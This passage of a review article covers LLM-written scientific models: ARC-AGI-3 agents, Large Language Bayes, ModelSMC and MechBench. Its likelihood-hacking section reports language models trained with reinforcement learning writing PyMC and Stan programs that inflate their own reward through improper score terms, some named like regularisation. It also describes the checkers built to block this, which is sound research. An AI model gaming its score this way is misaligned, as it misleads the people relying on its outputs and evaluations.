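| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
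| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings. Prompts to simplify raised it by 3 to 8 points in three settings but lowered it in the weakest, perhaps because rewriting a half-understood world model can damage it. Verification added 0.6 to 8.6 points and scored highest in every setting, but used roughly two to three times as much computation as the textual version. The choice of model and effort generally mattered more than any of these techniques.

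Each game was attempted only once, so many of the differences could be luck. On one game, the verification version scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort but 100 with GPT-5.4 at the same effort. A difference that large in one game changes the 25-game average by almost 4 points. The verification version's consistent first place is better evidence for verification than any single margin, but the study cannot separate the effect of replay from that of the fixed structure and extra tools.

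The study tested whether an agent benefits from having to maintain a complete simulator, so the results don't show that code is unnecessary. All four versions could write and run Python, and the textual one could use short scripts at any time.

Rodionov later ran the textual and verification versions with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels. The textual version scored 96.0 and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The verification version scored 98.8, at more than three times the computing cost. At the next lower effort setting, the verification version still completed every level, while the textual version left five unsolved.

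The agents had no written rules, so they must have inferred them from play or recognised the games. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web searches, but the games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so the model may have seen them in training. If the agents did infer the rules, the failure in Aguilar Martín's experiments is not a general limit of language models. Those models received a fixed set of examples and error messages, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 can test a guess about the rules by acting in the game.

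## Statistical models written as programs: ModelSMC

Replaying a recorded game is a good test of a program because the same move always has the same result. Measurements of a patient or an epidemic involve chance. When a program models that chance, its output varies between runs, so even a correct program would almost never reproduce the recorded data exactly. Two recent systems, Large Language Bayes and ModelSMC, use language models to write such programs and instead score each one by the probability it assigns to the data.

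### Twenty flips of a coin

Suppose someone flips a coin 20 times, gets 14 heads, and wants to know how biased the coin is. A probabilistic program for this is short:

```
bias = random number between 0 and 1
heads = 0
repeat 20 times:
    with probability bias: heads = heads + 1
observe heads = 14
```

The first line samples a value for the unknown bias. The last line observes, which means it keeps only the runs that agree with the data. Inference is working out which biases are plausible given that restriction. A crude way to do it is to run the program a million times and discard every run that doesn't end with 14 heads. About 48,000 runs remain, and their biases, which average 0.68, approximate the posterior. Packages such as Stan and PyMC approximate it with much less wasted computation.

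The share of runs that survive, one in 21, is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over the model's unknown parameters. The table compares the marginal likelihoods of three programs.

| Program | Probability of 10 heads | Probability of 14 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Unknown bias between 0 and 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Bias fixed at 0.7 | 3.1% | 19.2% |

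The program with an unknown bias can always fit the data at least as well as the fair coin, because its bias can be set to 0.5. But if 10 of the 20 flips land heads, its marginal likelihood is only a little over a quarter of the fair coin's, because it spreads its probability evenly over all 21 possible results, from 0 to 20 heads. With 14 heads, its marginal likelihood is slightly higher than the fair coin's. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises needless flexibility without a separate rule about program length.

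The last row shows how to get around the penalty. Someone who has seen 14 heads can write 0.7 into the program as a constant, which leaves no unknown bias to average over. Narrowing the range of an unknown parameter also reduces the penalty, but by less. If the bias can only lie between 0.5 and 1, the probability of 14 heads rises from 4.8% to 9.2%. The penalty works as intended only if the modeller chooses the constants and ranges without looking at the data.

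### Averaging over a thousand programs

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) avoids this problem by not showing the data to the language model. Domke gave Llama-3.3-70B a description of a problem in ordinary English, the format of the data, and the quantity to predict. For most problems, the language model wrote 1,024 Stan programs. Stan then fitted each one that compiled, and Domke averaged their predictions, weighting each program by its marginal likelihood.

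Marginal likelihoods are usually tiny, so people work with their logarithms. If L is the log marginal likelihood of a program, its weight is e^L divided by the sum of e^L over all the programs. Take three programs that predict 4, 7 and 20:

| Log marginal likelihood | Relative to the best | Weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 87.6% | 4 |
| −12 | 0.135 | 11.8% | 7 |
| −15 | 0.0067 | 0.6% | 20 |

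The weighted average is about 4.45. A flat average, which ignores how well the programs explain the data, would be 10.3.

One of Domke's test problems was to predict whether it would rain the next day, given a record of 22 days. It had rained on eight of them, including the last three. Many of the generated programs treated the days as independent and put the chance of rain near 8 in 22, or 36%. Others modelled the tendency of wet days to follow wet days. The unweighted average of the programs' predictions was 57.3%. The weighted average was 79.3%, with most of the weight on a single program that modelled dependence over several days.

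A simple version of this can be worked out by hand. Suppose one program gives every day the same unknown chance of rain, and another gives each day the same unknown chance of matching the day before. In the record Domke prints, the weather matched the day before 17 times out of 21, though Domke gives the number of matches as 14. The program that links the days has a marginal likelihood about 28 times higher. It gives a 78% chance of rain, the other program gives 38%, and the average weighted by marginal likelihood is 77%.

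Domke also tested whether the wording of the description mattered, again with 14 heads in 20 flips. In one version, the user was almost sure the coin was a standard penny fresh from the US Mint, and in another, the user could see that the penny was bent. The language model in effect turned these remarks into priors, and the final estimates of the bias differed accordingly.

Results on the other problems were mixed. For a year of opinion polls, 568 programs worked, but one received essentially all the weight, and the weighted average was not obviously better than the flat one. The same was true of a problem about city temperatures. The hardest problem concerned the density of gold along a rod. Domke generated 16,384 programs for it, of which only 71 worked with the larger dataset. One again received nearly all the weight, but this time the weighted average was clearly better.

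One program often gets nearly all the weight, because small advantages multiply across observations. A program that gains 0.05 log units on each of 200 observations finishes 10 units ahead, at odds of about 22,000 to 1. Averaging then amounts to choosing one program. The weights are also sensitive to errors in the calculation. Domke estimated each marginal likelihood from a lower bound, and a bound that is 3 log units too low cuts a program's weight by a factor of about 20.

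### Weights only compare the programs on the list

The weights always add up to 100%, however bad the programs are. Log marginal likelihoods of −100, −102 and −105 would give the same weights as −10, −12 and −15. If a fourth program with a log marginal likelihood of −5 were added to the three in the table, it would get 99% of the weight. An 87.6% weight can therefore look like strong support for a program that is only the best of a poor group.

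A predictive check can reveal this because it compares a program with the data instead of with other programs. Suppose nobody had thought of linking one day's rain to the next. Under the independent-days program, the eight wet days are equally likely to fall in any order. Shuffling the days at random gives about ten changes between wet and dry on average, and only 0.3% of the possible orders have four or fewer. The real record has four, so something is wrong with the program.

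But someone has to choose what to compare. Comparing the number of wet days would have shown no problem here, because the program gets that number right. A check can also be too lenient if it uses the same data that the program's parameters were fitted to, because fitting has already brought the program's output closer to those data.

Problems with the fitting itself need a different test. Stan explores the plausible parameter values with a chain of small random steps, and Domke ran two chains for each program. If the two chains settle on different ranges of values, their results aren't reliable. Agreement is some evidence that Stan has fitted the program properly, but the program may still describe the weather poorly.

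### Simulators whose likelihood nobody can write down

Stan needs a formula for the probability of the data, and many scientific simulators don't have a usable one. For example, an epidemic simulator might decide at random, thousands of times, who infects whom. The simulator is easy to run, but the likelihood of a set of daily case counts is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of infection that could produce them, and there are far too many to add up.

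Simulation-based inference estimates the likelihood from the simulator's output, without a formula. Keeping only the runs that match the data, as in the coin example, would not work with dozens of measurements, because practically no run would match all of them. Instead, the software runs the simulator a few thousand times, each time with parameters drawn from the prior, and trains a neural network on these runs to estimate how the output is distributed for any parameter setting. Given the real data, the network returns an estimated likelihood for each setting. Averaging these likelihoods over the prior gives an estimated marginal likelihood.

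ModelSMC uses this to score simulators that a language model has written. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses a network called TabPFN for the estimates. TabPFN is already trained on many tables of numbers, so it can take the simulated runs as examples without retraining for each candidate. The simulators can be in any programming language and can contain steps that methods based on calculus can't handle.

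Long recordings have to be shortened first. For a neuron, the researchers replaced each voltage trace with seven numbers: the spike count, the mean and standard deviation of the resting voltage, and four describing the overall distribution of voltages. None of the seven records when the spikes occur, so two simulators that differ only in spike timing would get the same score.

### Revising a population of simulators

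The "SMC" in ModelSMC stands for sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that keep a population of weighted guesses about something unknown. Aircraft-tracking programs, for example, can keep thousands of guesses about a plane's position, drop those that don't fit the radar data, and copy those that do. In ModelSMC, each guess is a complete simulator.

In the main experiments, ModelSMC used a population of 50 candidate programs and ran for 15 rounds. It starts each round by resampling the candidates at random in proportion to their weights, so a candidate with a high weight may be copied several times and one with a low weight is usually dropped. It then leaves about 80% of the population unchanged. For each of the rest, a language model receives a description of the task, the code of up to three recent ancestors, and a written diagnosis of each ancestor, then writes a new version with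 one or two changes. ModelSMC estimates the new version's marginal likelihood and uses it as the weight. In a separate call, the language model diagnoses what is still wrong. It also diagnoses programs that crash, so a later revision can repair them.

A full search produces about 150 new simulators, which is much more efficient than writing thousands of programs from scratch and hoping that a few are good. Li, Fox and Goodman's loop also revised programs after criticism, but it passed only the best to the next round. ModelSMC gives weaker candidates some chance of reaching the next round, and treats the final population as an approximate posterior over models.

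That interpretation depends on assumptions that the real system does not meet. Wahl and colleagues prove that the weighted population converges to the true posterior as the number of candidates grows without limit, provided the likelihoods are exact and the language model has some chance of writing every plausible simulator. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this last condition. If it fails, the population converges to the posterior over the models that the language model can propose. ModelSMC also used only 50 candidates, whereas sequential Monte Carlo normally uses between 100 and 100,000.

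The feedback causes another difficulty. A language model that has read a diagnosis based on the data is more likely to propose simulators that fit those data, so the data count twice: once in the proposal and again in the weight. The exact weight would be

marginal likelihood × (chance of proposing the model without the data) ÷ (chance of proposing it with the feedback)

If feedback makes a mechanism ten times more likely to appear, each simulator that contains it should lose nine tenths of its weight. ModelSMC leaves out the correction because nobody can calculate these probabilities for a language model, and the paper says so. In the worst case, a language model could use the feedback to adjust constants in the code, like the bias of 0.7 in the coin program. Large Language Bayes doesn't have this problem, but its language model can't learn from failed attempts.

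How strongly the weights favour one simulator over another also depends partly on the formula chosen to combine the likelihoods. The main formula in the February 2026 preprint takes their geometric mean over the observations, for numerical stability. Suppose one simulator's log-likelihood is one unit higher than another's on each of ten recordings. The geometric mean gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in its favour, while multiplying the likelihoods, as the rules of probability require for independent recordings, gives odds of 22,000 to 1. The appendix describes an adjustable version of the formula that multiplies them by default.

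### Tests on an epidemic, a kidney and a neuron

The researchers first tested the weighting without a language model. They generated data from one of 20 random probability distributions and had the algorithm choose among all 20. The true distribution soon made up about 80% of the population of candidates. This was close to the maximum possible, because the algorithm replaced a fifth of the candidates at random in each round. The paper concludes that ModelSMC reliably identifies the true model once the language model has proposed it. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the 20 distributions were easy to tell apart with 1,000 observations, and rival theories of how a kidney works may be harder to distinguish.

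The other tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default. Three of the researchers, Wahl, Macke and Gedon, are grantees of Anthropic's AI for Science programme, according to the company's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026). One of these tests used the standard epidemic model of susceptible, infected and recovered people. The search started from a program in which the number of people in each group never changed. Since the model is almost a century old and widely covered in textbooks, this mainly tested whether the system works.

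One baseline was a version of ModelSMC with a population of one, in which the language model keeps revising its latest attempt. The other, FunSearch+, adapts an earlier evolutionary method and works only with Python, so it could not run on the kidney simulator. The table shows the median log marginal likelihood of the best simulator from each of ten searches. Higher is better, and values can be positive because the likelihood of a continuous measurement is a density, which can exceed one.

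| System | ModelSMC | Population of one | FunSearch+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 45,835 | 57,028 | 48,794 |
| Neuron | −256.0 | −243.3 | −254.6 |
| Kidney | −42.9 | −36.5 | – |

In the paper's extended results, the population of one did best on all three systems. The main table of the February preprint puts ModelSMC ahead on all three, so the ranking is not stable. The paper says in its discussion of computing requirements that the methods' confidence intervals overlap on all three systems, but in the extended results they do not overlap for the kidney. These results give little sign that a population finds a better single simulator than repeatedly revising one does, so the case for a population has to be that it shows which alternatives remain.

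For the kidney test, the researchers took a published simulator of how the kidney regulates potassium and replaced the part that controls the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC had to restore the missing part using data from a 1972 experiment in which healthy volunteers on four diets received potassium by infusion. The data contained only 40 measurements, of two substances at five times for each diet.

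In every search, nearly all the weight went to a narrow family of feedback mechanisms that closely resembled the original, and almost none went to simulators with quite different mechanisms. Wahl and colleagues conclude that the data can rule out broad classes of hypotheses. That may be true of the mechanisms the language model proposed, but the 40 measurements can't rule out a mechanism it never proposed. The final weights would look the same whether the data had ruled out a mechanism or the model had never proposed it. The language model may also have known the original simulator, which was published in 2022.

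In the predictive check for the kidney, simulated potassium and aldosterone closely followed the measurements. However, the same 40 measurements had determined the weights. The check could have exposed a family of models that all fitted badly, but it is weak evidence about how accurate the simulator would be on a fifth diet.

The neuron test was closer to real research because nobody had removed anything from the starting model. This was the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which explains a neuron's electrical spikes by the flow of sodium and potassium through channels in its membrane. The basic version does not match real recordings exactly. Given ten recordings from the mouse cortex, ModelSMC had to find additional channels that would reduce the mismatch.

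Across ten searches, ModelSMC produced 1,445 usable candidates, which a language model sorted by the channels they added. Three quarters added only an M-type channel (a slow potassium channel), and this family ranked first in nine of the ten searches. Most of the others combined the M-type channel with another channel. In the search that the paper illustrates, the best simulator also reproduced how real neurons slow their firing during a steady stimulus, which the basic model reproduced poorly. This is better evidence than a higher score would be, because the score is computed from seven numbers that don't include the timing of spikes.

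Even so, neuroscientists have long known that M-type channels slow a neuron's firing, so a language model could have suggested one without any data. The researchers also told the model in the prompt that ion channels were missing. The search was not set up to find other possible causes of the mismatch, such as the neuron's branching shape, which the simulator reduces to a single compartment. The agreement between searches shows that the same language model repeatedly reaches the same answer when given the same prompt and data. The researchers describe their contribution as a method and do not claim a new discovery.

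The paper also reports the method's limitations. Each candidate neuron model needed 5,000 simulated runs, or roughly 750,000 for a whole search. The estimated likelihoods can be biased if the network is a poor fit for a simulator, and the results are limited by the language model's ability to propose good structures. There is also no good measure yet of how similar two simulators are, which makes a population of long programs hard to summarise.

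The neuron results do show one advantage of keeping a population. Several combinations of channels explained the recordings about equally well, and a search that returned only its best simulator would have hidden this. The recordings contain the voltage but not the separate currents that produce it, so different sets of channels can add up to nearly the same trace. Blocking one type of channel with a drug and recording again could help distinguish these combinations.

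## Programs that inflate their own score: the likelihood hacking experiments

Comparing programs by marginal likelihood makes sense only if the probabilities that each program assigns to all possible data add up to 1, a property called normalisation. Stan and PyMC do not enforce this property. They calculate a program's log score by running the program, and one line of code can add any number to that score.

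Here is what four programs might report for a single toss of a coin:

| Program | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fair coin, with 2 added to the log score | 3.69 | 3.69 | 7.39 |
| Bias set to match the result | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair coin, with the toss counted twice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The second program predicts exactly as well as the first, but its log score is 2 higher however the coin lands. It also scores higher than every honest program, including one that correctly predicts the toss with certainty, because no probability can be above 1.

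Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) named this failure in *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis*. Safeguarded AI, a British programme that aims to base safety proofs on AI-written models, funded their work. They define a program as hacking the likelihood if its total over all possible data is not 1. This includes the last program in the table, even though it only lowers its own score. Counting data twice can raise the score when measurements are continuous, because a density can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre, so counting a measurement there twice raises its contribution to the likelihood from about 4 to about 16.

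This is possible because PyMC has a function called Potential, which adds "an arbitrary term to the model log-probability", according to its documentation. Stan has an equivalent. Modellers use these functions to write priors and likelihoods that the package does not supply. Adding a constant does not affect the posterior, because rescaling the posterior to add up to one cancels it, and Stan even drops constants to save computation. But the constant does change the marginal likelihood, and a predictive check would not reveal it, because PyMC ignores Potential terms when it generates simulated data.

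ModelSMC estimates likelihoods from the simulators' output, which protects it from the simplest version of likelihood hacking. Domke's language model never received its programs' scores, so nothing pushed it to inflate them.

### Rewarding a language model for high scores

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Karwowski and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion adjustable numbers, to write PyMC programs for three binary observations, such as three coin tosses. The reward was the log marginal likelihood, capped at 20. At each training step, the model made 160 attempts at each of five prompts, and attempts that earned a higher reward than others at the same prompt were made more likely.

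Three tosses have only eight possible results, so the researchers could estimate the probability a program gives each one and add them up. An honest program with an unknown bias between 0 and 1 gives a probability of 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails, and 1/12 to each of the other six sequences, for a total of 1. Its log score is −1.39 if all three tosses match and −2.48 otherwise. A log score above zero would mean a probability above 1, so any program with a positive score must be improper.

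| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs written | 23,053 | 22,257 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Valid programs with a Potential term | 804 | 606 |
| Programs that scored above zero | 64 | 42 |
| Programs that reached the cap of 20 | 5 | 12 |

A log score of 20 corresponds to a "probability" of 485 million. In one of the simplest exploits, a constant term multiplied the probability of every result by about 10,000.

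Every five steps, the researchers added up the probabilities for a small sample of programs. At step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run was improper. But the paper's appendix lists an exploit from the first batch, with a score of 7.62. The model could evidently write such programs when training had hardly begun, and its instructions listed Potential among the permitted functions.

It is less clear how much training increased exploitation. In the two runs, 4.6% and 3.6% of valid programs contained a Potential term, and the paper compares these shares with an exploit rate of under 1% among seven untrained models. The measures differ, because a Potential term can lower a score or raise it too little to bring it above zero. The untrained models were also different from the ones trained in the runs. In both runs, fewer than 0.4% of valid programs scored above zero.

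That figure is an undercount, though, because an improper program can score zero or below. A program that adds 1 to an honest score of −2.48 is improper but scores −1.48. Another generated program, like the third program in the first table, calculated its prediction from the tosses it was meant to predict. It gives each of the eight sequences a probability of 1, for a total of 8, and its log score is exactly zero.

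Some of the added terms had names such as "regularisation", which normally means a penalty on extreme values. The paper calls this camouflage, but the model could also have been imitating the PyMC code it learned from, in which people use Potential for regularisation.

In a second experiment, a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote Stan programs for fitting a straight line. One program added its squared errors to its score, so worse predictions scored higher. Its reward was about 1,842, compared with an average of about −3. During training, the model's output collapsed into near-copies of a few honest programs. Exploits became slightly more frequent, but the increase could be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence that models find exploits unaided, because one of its eight system prompts included a program that counted the data twice, labeled a "compact high-score pattern".

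### A language whose programs always total 1

Karwowski and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the programming language. They define a small probabilistic language with three conditions:

1. The program observes each data point exactly once and cannot use it for anything before then.
2. The program cannot add free terms to its score.
3. The program cannot add two densities together to make a new one.

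The first condition excludes the third and fourth programs in the coin table, and the second excludes the program with the bonus. The third condition is needed because adding two densities that each total 1 gives a total of 2. Mixing them is still allowed, for example with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, because the result totals 1.

The conditions restrict data less than they might seem to, because a program can use a data point freely once it has observed it. Suppose a program gives the first toss an even chance of heads, then gives the second toss an 80% chance of matching the first. Two heads have a probability of 0.4, as do two tails, and each of the mixed sequences has 0.1. In general, if q is the probability that the program assigns, the total for two tosses is

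Σ q(y₁) · q(y₂ | y₁)

where the sum runs over every combination of the tosses y₁ and y₂. For any fixed first toss, the probabilities of the second add up to 1, because condition 3 allows only proper distributions. This leaves Σ q(y₁), which is 1 for the same reason. Each further data point adds one more factor of this kind. Condition 1 ensures that there is exactly one factor per data point, and condition 2 that there are no others.

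The total is still 1 when the bias is unknown, because it is 1 for each possible value of the bias and averaging over those values leaves it at 1. If the program chooses between two branches at random, both branches have to observe the same data, so each totals 1 and so does their mixture. The full proof covers every kind of statement in the language in this way, with integrals in place of sums for continuous data.

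### What a high score then means

When the probabilities a program assigns to all possible results must sum to 1, the program can raise its score for some results only by lowering it for others. The table shows the average log score per toss over many new tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

| Program's chance of heads | Average log score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.611 |
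| 90% | −0.765 |
| 50%, with 2 added to the log score | 1.307 |

Among the honest programs, the true one wins. This holds for any data. If h is the true distribution and q the program's, then

average log score = Σ h log h − KL(h, q)

The first term does not depend on the program. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from h and is zero only when they are the same. Raising the average score therefore brings the program closer to the truth. This fails for the improper program in the last row, which outscores the true program by almost 2 without being any closer to it.

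The result concerns averages over new data. A program can meet all three conditions and still hard-code the observed tosses as certain, which is a more extreme version of fixing the coin's bias at 0.7. The formal set-up therefore scores programs on data that their writer has not seen.

### Checkers for PyMC and Stan

The researchers built a checker for each package. SafePyMC inspects a model before fitting and rejects it if it contains a Potential term or a custom density, or if its observations are not tied to the data provided. It rejected all 20 exploits in a collection from the training runs and accepted the one honest program they tried.

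This test was easy because the 20 exploits came from the highest-scoring programs, which relied on Potential, so a rule against Potential was enough to catch them. The three rules, as the paper describes them, would not stop a program from calculating its prediction from the data. Python also lets a program alter almost anything while it runs, and the researchers accept that no checker for PyMC can be complete.

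Stan's syntax is stricter, which allows a stronger checker. SafeStan enforces the conditions of the small language when it compiles a program. Karwowski and colleagues tried a lighter version during 12 training steps, first translating each PyMC program into Stan. This version penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment contained the word "Potential".

The abstract in one version of the paper says that SafeStan "prevents" likelihood hacking during training, while the version Karwowski and colleagues published in the conference proceedings says "suppresses". Even "suppresses" is a strong word for the evidence from SafeStan alone. In samples from six runs without any checker, 11 of 961 programs were improper. None of the 218 programs sampled from the SafeStan run were, but at the rate seen without a checker, a sample that small would contain no improper programs about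 8% of the time. The evidence is much stronger with the addition of two other runs, in which GPT-5.2 judged the programs, because none of the 420 programs sampled from those were improper either.

A restricted language is useful only if it can still express the models scientists need. The researchers had a language model translate 1,163 published Stan models into SafeStan, then ran the originals and the translations to confirm that the results matched. Of these, 315 needed no change and 406 needed only mechanical changes, such as reordering statements, for a total of 721 (62%).

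The most common obstacle, in 164 models, was an improper prior, such as one that treats every number from minus infinity to infinity as equally likely. Its total probability is infinite, so the model has no valid marginal likelihood, although its posterior may be sensible. Replacing such priors with very wide proper ones, and adding a built-in way to mix distributions, would raise the number of compatible models to about 925, or 80%. But someone would have to choose the width, and making a very wide prior ten times wider cuts the marginal likelihood to roughly a tenth. The models that would still be incompatible include standard methods for estimating animal populations from recaptures and for analysing survival times.

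The theorem covers an idealised language with exact numbers and no recursion. Real software rounds its numbers and can overflow, and the rewards in the main experiment were estimates from 500 random samples. A program that satisfies every condition could still get a high score from an error in that estimate. Karwowski and colleagues leave such failures to future work, and expect more of them with models whose likelihood nobody can calculate exactly.

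### Normalised but wrong

Normalisation also does not show whether a model is true. Suppose a clinic averages four missed appointments a day, with a variance of 12. The Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts, forces the variance to equal the mean. Under a Poisson program, a day with twelve or more missed appointments should therefore occur about once every three years. Under a negative binomial distribution, which can match both the mean and the variance, it should occur about once every 26 days. Both programs' probabilities sum to 1, so SafeStan has no grounds to reject either.

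Language models often make mistakes of this kind. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write 45 programs each from neutral descriptions of a problem. Of each model's programs that ran, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) were statistically wrong when compared with a known correct program. Checking that a program ran and returned finite numbers caught none of the wrong programs.

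Checks of a program's internal consistency do little better. One such check, simulation-based calibration, generates simulated data from a program and tests whether fitting the program to them recovers the parameter values that produced them. Like a normalisation check, it does not use the real data. When Xu and colleagues tried it on 200 deliberately flawed programs, it flagged 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate on correct ones. Scoring predictions on held-out data caught 59%, and a combination of checks that did not require a known correct program caught 62% to 78%.

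Telling a language model that a flawed program has passed its tests can even make the model less likely to fix it. In 228 attempts to repair flawed programs, models succeeded 36% of the time when told only that the program might be wrong, 27% when told that it had passed its tests, and 46% when given the results of statistical checks. Nobody seems to have tested whether a certificate of normalisation also lowers the success rate, but it would be just as irrelevant to the flaw as the passed tests.

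A model can also predict well and have the wrong cause, as the refitted model of the tank did. Xu and colleagues point out that predictive checks cannot even detect when a model has cause and effect reversed. Suppose a switch is on half the time, and its lamp lights 90% of the time when the switch is on and never when it is off. One program picks the switch's position first and then the lamp's state. Another picks the lamp's state first, making it lit 45% of the time. It then turns the switch on whenever the lamp is lit, and with a probability of 1 in 11 when the lamp is dark. The two programs give every combination of switch and lamp the same probability, so they get the same score on any amount of data. But if someone unscrews the bulb, the first program correctly predicts that the switch will still be on half the time, while the second predicts 9%.

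## Different models that fit the same data: MechBench

The two programs for the switch and the lamp fit every possible record equally well, so no amount of watching could show which one is right. A model or parameter is identifiable if the available data could in principle single it out. A parameter θ is identifiable if, whenever two values θ₁ and θ₂ give the same predictions for every available measurement, θ₁ = θ₂.

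Identifiability can fail in two ways. Structural non-identifiability means that even perfect, unlimited data of the same kind would not distinguish between the candidates. Practical non-identifiability means that perfect data would, but the available data are too few, too noisy or too narrow in range.

The hydrologist Keith Beven popularised the looser term "equifinality" for cases where many models perform about equally well. A modeller can often reproduce a river's recorded flow with thousands of different settings for how fast water runs off the surface and seeps through the soil. All of these models simplify the landscape, so none is exactly true, and Beven asks which ones are good enough.

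### Three laws for one recording

Suppose the temperature along a rod, at position x and time t, is exactly u = e^(x+t). Its rate of change in time, u_t, its slope along the rod, u_x, and its curvature, u_xx, are all e^(x+t) too. Three different laws therefore fit the data perfectly. The last column of the table shows what each predicts for a different starting state, a sine wave of height 1.

| Law | Meaning | The sine wave after one unit of time |
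|---|---|---|
| u_t = u | Each point grows by itself | Height 2.72, same place |
| u_t = u_x | The pattern moves left | Height 1, one unit to the left |
| u_t = u_xx | Heat spreads along the rod | Height 0.37, same place |

Any mixture of the three terms whose coefficients add up to 1 fits the data equally well. The recording has no noise, and extending it forever would not resolve the ambiguity, so this is structural non-identifiability. SINDy's library would contain three identical columns, with no basis for choosing between them. Preferring the simplest law would not help, since each of the three has one term with a coefficient of 1.

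Scholl and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* that earlier work on recovering equations had mentioned this problem only once and had never analysed it. For laws that are sums of library terms, the answer is unique if no column of the library is a linear combination of the others. Richer data can meet this condition. For example, u = e^(x+t) + e^(2x+4t) obeys the heat law, u_t = u_xx, but it also fits u_t = 3u_x − 2u. Adding e^(3x+9t) to u leaves the heat law as the only fit that uses u, u_x and u_xx.

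Noise complicates the test because it makes columns that would otherwise be identical look slightly different. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) presents tests that allow for noise and can also indicate that there is too much noise to decide.

Looking for equations with few terms can make it harder to identify a unique model. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) cites a result that sparse linear systems, unlike dense ones, have a real chance of being non-identifiable. For example, if most coefficients are zero, two variables may both stay constant, which makes their columns indistinguishable in any regression.

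A method can also select a unique answer that is not the true one. Morina and Holler (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, keep the known physics and learn only the missing part. They prove that, with complete, noise-free measurements, exactly one of the solutions that fit the data minimises a penalty. The known physics rules out many alternatives, but the choice among the rest may depend on the penalty. For the rod, choosing the smallest coefficients gives u_t = (u + u_x + u_xx)/3. This answer is unique, but it is wrong if the rod simply conducts heat.

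Different forces can also produce the same motion. A body circling at a fixed distance could be held by an inverse-square pull, like gravity, or by one that grows in proportion to distance, like a spring's. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) uses this pair to show that even an endless, noise-free recording may not be enough to identify a law. If the two pulls are equal at the observed distance, the spring's is eight times as strong as the other at twice that distance.

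### Two enzymes

As in the earlier drug example, an enzyme breaks down a substance at a rate that levels off as the concentration S rises:

rate = Vmax · S / (Km + S)

Vmax is the highest possible rate, and Km is the concentration at which the rate reaches half of Vmax.

| Model | Vmax | Km | Rate at S = 1 | Rate at S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 0.0990 | 9.1 |
| B | 20 | 200 | 0.0995 | 16.7 |

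When the concentration S is much smaller than Km, the rate is close to (Vmax/Km) · S, and Vmax/Km is 0.1 in both models. If each measurement has an error of 5%, telling A from B would take about 400 measurements at a concentration of 1, but only one at 1,000. This is practical non-identifiability, because exact measurements at two different concentrations would determine both Vmax and Km.

The same enzyme example also has a structural problem. Vmax is the amount of enzyme multiplied by the speed of each molecule, and the rate depends on these two quantities only through Vmax. Measuring the rate at every substrate concentration would still not distinguish a large amount of slow enzyme from a small amount of fast enzyme.

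Current software rarely recovers such reactions. *SysBio-SR* (2026) tests programs that try to find the reactions in a biological system from concentrations recorded over time. It scores them from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and false reactions. The best program, KineSelect, scored 0.503 on simpler reactions, whose rates are proportional to the product of the concentrations. On reactions whose rates level off, like the enzyme's, it scored 0.059, and the two other programs scored zero. A library without the right terms explains part of the failure, but KineSelect had suitable terms and still missed almost all of these reactions.

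### One rhythm from many circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small neural circuit that produces the rhythm for moving part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Each version had three model cells, but the connection strengths and neuron properties varied. Very different combinations produced practically indistinguishable rhythms.

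The researchers suggested that real animals may differ from one another in the same way. If so, there is no single correct set of parameters. Averaging the good sets can also fail. For example, if a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 36, the pairs 4 and 9, and 9 and 4, both work, but their average, 6.5 and 6.5, gives 42.25.

Prediction error can suggest the right number of hidden variables before a model has captured them. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained networks on simulated currents and voltages from the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. They hid the three gate variables, which describe how far the neuron's channels are open. Prediction error dropped sharply once a network had three internal numbers, but recovery of the gates under new patterns of stimulation kept improving up to five or six.

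### Scoring the law and the mechanism separately

Most tests of equation discovery, including LLM-SRBench, require only the law that connects the observed quantities. MechBench also requires the mechanism, the hidden parts and causes that produce the law. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, from the Tsinghua group that built SRHarness, presented the benchmark in *MechBench* (2026). 机器之心 describes how it works.

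The problems come from 16 families of real mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The researchers change each mechanism in one or more scientifically meaningful ways, so that an agent cannot recite the answer from a textbook. They then derive the law that the changed mechanism implies, eliminate the hidden quantities, and generate data. The agent receives the data and some scientific background, and must return both the law and the mechanism. The benchmark has 512 problems and a separate core set of 80 for closer analysis.

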